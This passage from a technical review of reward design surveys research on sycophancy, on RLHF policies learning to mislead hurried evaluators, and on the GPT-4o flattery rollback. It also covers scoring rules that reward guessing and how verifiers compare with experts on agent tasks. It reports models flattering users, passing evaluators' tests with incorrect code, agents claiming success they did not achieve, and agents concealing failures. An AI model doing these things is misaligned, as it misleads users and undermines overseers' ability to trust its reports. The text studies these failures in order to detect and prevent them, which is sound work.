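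In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from the base model through imitation training and preference training to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of the later checkpoints had been through only imitation training, so a developer who fixes the preference reward may still have to fix the example answers used in imitation training.

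### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a small coding model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

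The story task used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
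|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward would have passed an ordinary validation. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. The programs' actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward's correlation was higher because it tested programs on a few simple inputs, as the evaluators tended to do.

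After training, many incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained policy's program failed at least one of the evaluator's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. The trained policy's programs were also less modular and harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the policy's outputs were correct more often, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

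The story results are much less secure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut each story to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could score only how convincing an argument sounded. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the reward models' limited information as part of a realistic evaluation.

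Training with the Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when the critics used a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. When they truncated the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's software truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), a limit that may itself have encouraged dense code.

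The programming experiment is therefore still evidence that training on a reward modelled on hurried evaluators can make those evaluators err more often, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The corrected story experiment also shows why developers should check, before training, that the reward receives enough information to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

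OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and within days it judged the new version far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

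The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a user shares a poor business plan and two rewards score two possible replies.

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up |
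|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs-up score has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the flattering reply scores higher overall only when $0.5w > 0.3(1 - w)$, or $w > 0.375$. Above that weight, training pushes towards flattery on every such prompt, even though neither reward has become less accurate.

Most of OpenAI's checks before release looked good. Its automated tests found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was hardly an independent check, because its measures included the same thumbs-up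 data that the new reward came from.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The case still shows why validation needs expert judgement as a separate check. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

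### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A reward can encourage false answers even if it never marks one correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models guess like this partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave abstentions only partial credit. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

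GRPO creates the same incentive if the reward is right-or-wrong. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs abstain and one guesses. If the guess is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each abstention's is about −0.26. If the guess is wrong, all 16 outputs score 0 and there is no training signal. Training can therefore reinforce the guess but not discourage it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and scoring a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

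$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The table gives the expected score of answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
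| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the rule's penalty. In the earlier group with 15 abstentions, if $t$ is 0.9, a right guess has an advantage of +3.9 and a wrong one −3.9, although the penalty is nine times the reward. Training would then reinforce such guesses if they were right more than half the time, instead of more than 90% of the time. Leaving out the division restores the intended threshold.

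The choice of scoring rule also changes how good current models look. The website Live in the Future reports results for three models released before autumn 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. Since these add up to more than 100%, the second figure must be the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on 6%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score about 20 out of 100. A model with the same accuracy but Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36% would score about 42, though accuracy alone would rank the two equally.

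Vempala, a co-author of the paper, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title. The paper proves that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it does not measure how many of today's false answers come from that incentive. Benchmarks are also separate from training rewards, so a developer can train on one rule and publish results under another. The argument applies most directly to developers who use benchmark-style checks as the reward or choose between trained models by their accuracy.

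The rule also assumes that the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and a model that underestimates it will refuse questions it could have answered. A grader that accepts a share $e$ of wrong answers lowers the threshold from $t$ to $(t - e)/(1 - e)$. If it accepts 30% of them, a threshold of 0.75 falls to about 0.64. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that answers are not simply right, wrong or absent. A biography can contain one trivial error or ten serious ones, and a model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

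None of this weakens the case for giving abstentions more credit than wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer a model could find, but a model can always abstain. Developers should report the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a useless model that abstains on every question would have an error rate of zero.

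### Rewarding honesty directly

The easiest way to make a reward more honest is to change its instructions. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, then scored the answers with the same Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-N selection with this version produced fewer sycophantic answers than with the original, but many more than with an ideal reward. The reward model could evidently detect some of the falsehoods it normally failed to penalise, but instructions alone did not make it detect the rest.

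**Factuality checkers** split an answer into separate claims and check each one against a source. The formula that turns the results into a reward matters as much as the checker's accuracy. Suppose one biography contains nine true claims and one false one, and another contains a single true claim. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the first scores 0.9 and the second 1.0, so the policy learns to say very little. If each true claim adds 1 and each false one subtracts 3, as in the rule above with $t = 0.75$, the first scores 6 and the second 1. A policy can still earn reward by listing trivial facts, so the reward also needs some measure of relevance.

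To validate a checker, people with access to the sources should label individual claims from the current policy's answers. The developer can then count the false claims the checker accepts and the true ones it rejects. A general reward model is a poor substitute, since even the leading one in RewardBench 2 failed to pick the truthful answer on about 15% of the factuality questions.

**Calibration rewards** ask the model to state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), on training language models to reason about their uncertainty, as work in this direction. One simple reward sets $c$ to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and subtracts a squared error, known as the Brier score:

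$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore gains by stating its real confidence and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both terms are necessary because, with the squared error alone, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero.

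A developer can test such a reward by measuring the trained model's calibration on new questions and subjects, and by checking that its stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The second check is needed because a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is well calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are right.

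**Separately rewarded self-reports** encourage a model to be honest about its own work. After a task, the agent writes an account of what it did, and a second reward scores only the accuracy of that account. The two scores must be separate because an agent that was rewarded for a tax return it never filed, and would lose that reward by admitting it, learns to conceal the failure. With a separate score for the report, the agent is rewarded for an accurate admission whatever the result of the task.

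Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models can recognise many of their own mistakes when asked separately. However, a self-report cannot reveal an error the model does not recognise, and a grader without the action log may reward a convincing confession to something that never happened. To check the scores given to self-reports, the developer can include tasks with known failures and count how many the agent omits, as well as how many failures it reports on tasks it completed properly.

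### Whether one score can carry both honesty and helpfulness

Many developers add an honesty score to a helpfulness score, which sets a rate of exchange between the two. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, made the exchange explicit. A language model played a guide who advises a tourist choosing between mushrooms worth different numbers of points. If spots add one point to a mushroom's value, "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false but still steers the tourist to a good mushroom, while a true statement about a feature worth nothing does not help at all. The researchers described a speaker's aims as

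$$U = \lambda \, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1 - \lambda) \, U_{\text{honest}},$$

where honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and helpfulness is the value of the tourist's resulting choice. Under this formula, a false statement beats a true one if it is more helpful by over $2(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a lie must add 2 points of helpfulness. At $\lambda = 0.8$, half a point is enough.

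Honesty and helpfulness often do not conflict in practice. Liu and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in both pairs the trained model was more truthful and more helpful. GPT-4 was always truthful and usually helpful. But when smaller models reasoned before responding, they became more helpful and often less truthful. The experiment tested models from 2024 or earlier in an artificial game, so it is better evidence that the two aims can conflict than of how often they do in current models.

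A developer can refuse to trade honesty for approval by giving no reward to any answer that contains a false statement. This rule is sensible for a drug dose or a claim to have filed a return, but too strict for ordinary conversation, where people round prices and times to make them easier to use. The agent that told Mei Davis she could save 54 or 42 dollars did not mislead her. The rule should therefore depend on whether the statement would leave the user with a false belief that matters to their decision.

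Developers can update a policy with a single reward score, but that score isn't enough to judge whether the reward works. If helpfulness rises by 10 points and honesty falls by 5, their equally weighted sum still rises. Developers should record the two scores separately, and validate helpfulness against approval labels and honesty against labels based on checked facts.

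## Tests, rule checks and trajectory judges compared with experts on agent tasks

Agent tasks look easier to grade than conversation because an agent leaves a result, such as a changed file or a new database row, that a program can check however convincing the agent sounded. The program's verdict may still differ from an expert's, and some of the most careful evidence on whether they agree comes from coding tasks.

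### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a change, called a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that human developers wrote for their own fix. In the projects themselves, a maintainer must also approve the patch. Its author submits it as a pull request, and the maintainer reads it and either merges it or asks for changes.

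In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers, two from the scikit-learn project and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The pull requests came from four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The tests had passed 265 of them, and the other 31 had failed and served as a separate check.

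The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches but rated them about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned minor problems.

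METR used the 68% as the human baseline and divided every acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted ones. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

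The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject a third of good patches by chance and never accept a bad one. They accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, so the adjusted share of good patches is $0.39 / 0.68 \approx 57\%$. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share would be $(0.39 - 0.10)/(0.68 - 0.10) = 50\%$. The 57% estimate could also be too low. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their own projects, and accepted them more readily. The true baseline would then be below 68% and the gap smaller.

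The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. A 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so there is little doubt that a gap exists. METR found a similar gap when it counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

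The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality.** The patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.
- **Damage to other code.** The patch fixes the reported problem but breaks something else.
- **Core functionality.** The patch does not fix the problem, even though it passed the tests.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models. A developer who uses tests as a reward can add more tests to catch broken code and missing functionality,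 but needs a reviewer, human or automated, to assess style and readability.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and the problems were old. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer judging the code, so their gaps could reflect the project's standards or that person's strictness. The study includes no model released after September 2025. There is some sign that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, among models that led the field at release.

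An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from 2025, found an even wider gap. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests and judged none of them mergeable as they stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took per task.

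Much of the difference between the studies comes from their standards, since the 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a failure and the 2026 maintainers ignored them. But each of the 15 pull requests in the 2025 study had at least three kinds of fault, so all of them would have failed even without that criterion. The 2025 tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. A small fix leaves less room for poor documentation or awkward structure, so test-based rewards probably match maintainers' judgements better on small fixes than on large features.

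### Tests that reject correct code

METR's main analysis treats every patch that fails the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 problems. They would have merged a failing patch for only one of the 27 problems, which suggests that false negatives are rare.

OpenAI reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. People had already screened the benchmark to remove such tests but evidently missed many.

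The two results are compatible, mainly because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve. A test that rejects correct code makes a problem look hard, so defective tests are more common in this group. METR's 27 problems came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects.

OpenAI and METR also measured different things. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a patch that failed should have been merged. A patch that fails a defective test may still be bad. Suppose an agent fails 200 of the 500 problems, including all 82 with defective tests. If half of its patches for those 82 work correctly, and maintainers would merge 40% of the working ones, the tests have wrongly rejected about 16 mergeable patches, or 8% of the failures. METR's one in 27 is about 4%, but with so few problems the true rate could be as high as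 about 19%, a range that includes the 8% in this example.

The audit matters more for training than METR's figure. A developer who trains on hard problems, because the easy ones no longer provide a signal, selects for defective tests, as OpenAI's sample did. Before training on a problem the policy never solves, the developer should have someone read a few of the rejected solutions.

### Rule checks and judges on web tasks

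Benchmarks for agents that use websites often apply rules to check the agent's final answer or the state of the site. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules and 12 LLM judges with human experts. It collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on five benchmarks, covering tasks from shopping and forum posts to office software. Six researchers who work on web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating actions. When two people labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

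The table compares the benchmarks' own rules with the best judge, which used GPT-4o and was given the agent's actions, its reasoning and a text outline of the final page. The counts are calculated from the published percentages for the 1,106 test trajectories.

| | Rule checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trajectories accepted | 165 of 295 | 245 of 295 |
| Failed trajectories accepted | 32 of 811 | 106 of 811 |
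| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |

The rules missed 44% of the successes, often for trivial reasons. In one task, the agent must find the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" fails because the rule requires exactly the words "Acadia National Park". The judge accepted most of the successes, but it also accepted more than three times as many failures as the rules did.

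The rules' accuracy varies widely by benchmark. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, every trajectory the rules accepted was a real success, and they missed only 8% of successes. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they recognised one success out of eight. Rules work well when a task has one correct end state but badly when a correct answer can take many forms, so the overall figure of 55.9% is a poor guide to how well any particular rule works.

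Both methods also distort comparisons between agents. The next table shows percentage success rates on WebArena, a benchmark that runs copies of a shop, a forum and other sites.

| Agent | Experts | Rule checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while the rules and the judge both scored Qwen2.5-VL slightly higher. These small reversals come down to two or three tasks and could be chance. The judge also overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o, and that difference is harder to dismiss as chance. An error rate measured on one policy may therefore not hold for another.

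Lù and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and found that in many cases the judge had accepted the agent's own account of what it did. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge reported that it had made the purchase. A third failed several times to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

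An experiment with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, supports this reading. Its precision, the share of its acceptances that were right, was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 62.1% with both a screenshot and a text outline, and 60.7% with only the agent's actions and reasoning. Seeing the result thus made little difference to precision. The empty promise in the Mei Davis example involves the same weakness, except that these judges had some evidence and used it poorly.

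The judges were almost useless for detecting side effects. Experts found side effects in only 72 of the 1,106 trajectories (6.5%). The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of these but flagged more than 850 trajectories in total, for a precision of 7.7%, hardly better than flagging at random. A penalty based on its flags would have applied to about three quarters of all trajectories, nearly all of them harmless. The highest precision of any judge was 14.1%, from a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that caught fewer than half of the cases. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, since it asks about actions that "could lead to" side effects, which people may interpret differently. The study does not report how often experts agreed on this label. Developers can detect side effects better by comparing the state of the environment before and after the task, as AppWorld's tests do.

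The judges in this study are old, and better ones now exist. The comparison of rules with experts is less dated, because a rule that requires an exact string fails in the same way whichever model it checks.

### Verifiers built for computer use

Agents that operate a whole computer produce longer records, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and the decisive one may be in the middle. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a verifier designed for such records, which they call the Universal Verifier. It works in several steps:

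1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did, so that the criteria do not drift towards the agent's behaviour.
2. The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims where they conflict.
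4. A separate pass looks for side effects that no criterion anticipated, such as an unrequested warranty.
5. The verifier reports a process score for how well the agent worked and a yes-or-no outcome for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The last step judges the agent's process and outcome separately, whereas most rewards combine them. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, the process was good but the outcome was a failure. A reward based only on the outcome would penalise the agent for the login page, while one based only on the process would reinforce careful work even though the user didn't get the product.

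The study's main test uses human labels as the reference. In-house experts labelled 140 trajectories, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of 106 more. All came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. The table gives Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for the Universal Verifier and two earlier LLM judges.

| Verifier (underlying model) | Outcome, in-house labels | Outcome, outside labels | Process, in-house labels | Process, outside labels |
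|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

With a better underlying model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, and WebJudge's kappa on the in-house outcome labels fell. The verifier's design evidently matters, although the Universal Verifier also uses many more model calls per trajectory.

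The in-house figures are probably too high, because the lead researcher refined the verifier over 32 rounds while measuring its agreement on those same 140 trajectories. The outside labels are a fairer test. On those, the verifier accepted 8% of failed trajectories, compared with 1% on the in-house set. It rejected about 31% of successful trajectories in both sets.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, since the outside annotators' kappa with one another was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. This comparison favors the verifier because its target was the combined label of two or three annotators, which is easier to match than one person's label. The verifier may therefore still be well below human-level agreement. The low agreement on process also makes process labels an unreliable target for training,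 since two people who agree that the agent failed can easily disagree about how well it tried.

The outside annotators judged each trajectory twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with their outcome judgements rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators changed 16.6% of these judgements, nearly always from success to failure. One described crediting an agent for picking the right filters for a used Porsche, then noticing that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. Some changes clearly corrected mistakes, but people also tend to defer to a detailed explanation, and the study cannot separate the two effects. When validating a verifier, a developer should keep the annotators' first judgements as the reference and use the changed judgements to find errors in the first.

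The human labels in AgentRewardBench also contain errors. An expert on Rosset's team re-examined 30 trajectories that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and disagreed with 8 of the labels (27%). In one case, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The 27% is a rough estimate because only one expert checked the labels, using another team's guidelines on a small sample. If it held for all 295 successes in the test set, about 79 of them would be failures. The rules' recall could then be as high as 76%, provided that every trajectory accepted by both the rules and the annotators was a real success. The rules may therefore seem too strict partly because the annotators were too lenient.

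The same paper also compares three benchmarks' own judges with the Universal Verifier, so the reference here is a program rather than human judgement. WebVoyager's judge gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0% on the same trajectories. WebVoyager's judge is probably too lenient, because the verifier rarely accepted failures in the human tests. But the verifier also rejected almost a third of real successes, so 71.0% is likely to be too low.

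Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement with people in *CUA-Universe*, for which they generated training tasks for 16 desktop applications. A judge based on GPT-5.4 scored each trajectory from 0 to 1, and trajectories scoring at least 0.75 became training data. Three annotators, who did not see these scores, labelled 480 accepted and 480 rejected trajectories. They found 475 of the accepted trajectories fully successful and the other five partly successful. Of the rejected ones, 25 were full successes, 406 were partial successes and 49 were failures. After weighting the sample to match how often the judge accepts trajectories, the kappa was 0.94.

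Several things favour the judge. A reviewing agent had already removed or rewritten tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The judge could read command output and evidence about exported files, which are better than a screenshot or an agent's summary. It is also a far newer model than the judges in AgentRewardBench. The study does not report how often the three annotators agreed or how they settled differences, so there is no level of human agreement to compare the judge with. The result shows that a judge can be very accurate on clear tasks with good evidence, but it does not transfer to vague requests on live websites.

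Sometimes the record of an agent's run doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge it. If the agent closed a document, for example, a screenshot cannot show whether it was saved with the right contents. After the agent finishes, a judge model in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists what to check, and a second model, the probe, opens menus and files on the same computer to check it. The judge learns through reinforcement learning what to check and when to stop. If every slide in a presentation needs notes, it can stop once the probe finds one slide without them.

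This study compares its trained judge with the benchmarks' own rule checks, which are also programs. Averaged over a desktop, a mobile and a web benchmark, the trained judge agreed with the checks 74.1% of the time. Untrained judges with the same probe, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, reached 68% to 70%. On the desktop benchmark, the trained judge's agreement was 74.1% without the probe and 82.0% when it could use the probe twice, which is good evidence that looking inside the computer helps. On the web benchmark, tested on only 100 trajectories, the trained judge's advantage was negligible, with 62.75% agreement against 61.5% for the same small model without training.

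How often a verifier agrees with rule checks gives only a rough idea of how often it agrees with people. Suppose the rule checks are right about 90% of desktop trajectories and the verifier agrees with them on 82%. If the verifier repeats every mistake the rules make, it is right only 72% of the time. If all of those mistakes are among the disagreements, it is right 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on the rules' verdicts, so it may have learned their mistakes too. Having people label a hundred of the disagreements would narrow the range considerably.

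### Why the success rate matters

Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds, as the earlier comparison of a weak and a stronger policy showed. If the policy succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, and the verifier accepts a share $R$ of successes (its recall) and a share $F$ of failures (its false-positive rate), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sR}{sR + (1-s)F}.$$

If a verifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, only 64% of the trajectories it accepts are good when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, but 94% are good when the policy succeeds half the time. The table also covers a very weak policy and a stricter verifier with the same recall.

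| True success rate | Precision with 5% false positives | Precision with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

The Universal Verifier's two test sets show the same effect in real data. The published figures imply that somewhat more than half of the in-house trajectories were successful, but only about one in six of the externally labelled ones. Precision was almost 100% on the in-house set but only about 60% to 65% on the externally labelled set, despite a false-positive rate of only 8%. Part of the drop comes from the higher false-positive rate on the second set, and the rest from its smaller share of successes.

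The same calculation applies to AgentRewardBench, where the rules accepted 3.9% of failures and the GPT-4o judge accepted 13.1%. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, precision would be 61% for the rules and 41% for the judge. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it would be 93% for the rules and 86% for the judge. These figures assume that the error rates stay the same as the policy changes, which is doubtful given the judge's results on Qwen2.5-VL.

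Averages also hide the tasks that the policy cannot do at all, where every accepted trajectory is a false positive. If GRPO uses groups of 16 attempts and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of failures, with independent errors, it would be expected to accept at least one attempt in $1 - 0.95^{16} = 56\%$ of groups on these tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the figure is 15%. Training on these groups would reinforce a failure, with no correct attempt to offset it. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving out tasks that the policy almost never solves, or by having a person or a stricter verifier confirm the first few successes on each task.

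### Learning from users' reactions

Expert labels cost too much to cover every kind of task, but a company with a coding agent in daily use can also use its users' reactions as labels. Users merge, discard or partly rewrite a patch, ask the agent to try again, or click a rating button. A developer can train a critic on these reactions, meaning a model that reads a trajectory and predicts how the user would respond. The prediction can serve as a reward or help choose among several attempts.

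Such a critic could learn to detect problems that tests miss. For example, a user who deletes a verbose patch is objecting to its quality, much as METR's maintainers did. The critic could also cover tasks that have no tests, such as explaining code or planning a change.

Most sessions end without any clear reaction from the user. One remedy is to have a language model mark every session for behaviour visible in the record, such as whether the agent ignored an instruction or edited files it had no reason to touch. The critic then learns to predict these marks on all sessions, and users' reactions on the few sessions that have them. The marks give the critic far more to learn from, but they include the marking model's errors, so the developer needs to check them against people's marks.

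Users also choose when to react. Suppose the agent succeeds in 600 of 1,000 sessions, and users leave feedback after 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The developer receives 12 positive and 40 negative reactions, so only 23% of the feedback is positive even though the agent succeeded 60% of the time. A critic trained on this feedback would underestimate the agent's success rate, although it could still rank attempts correctly. The ranking suffers too if users complain about crashes but never notice subtle bugs, because the critic learns to penalise only the faults that users notice.

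A merge is also a noisy label, because maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had merged. Rating buttons measure user satisfaction, which OpenAI found with GPT-4o did not always mean the answer was correct. To validate a critic, a developer should draw sessions at random, including those where the user stayed silent, and have experienced programmers judge the work without seeing how the user reacted.

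### What false positives and false negatives teach

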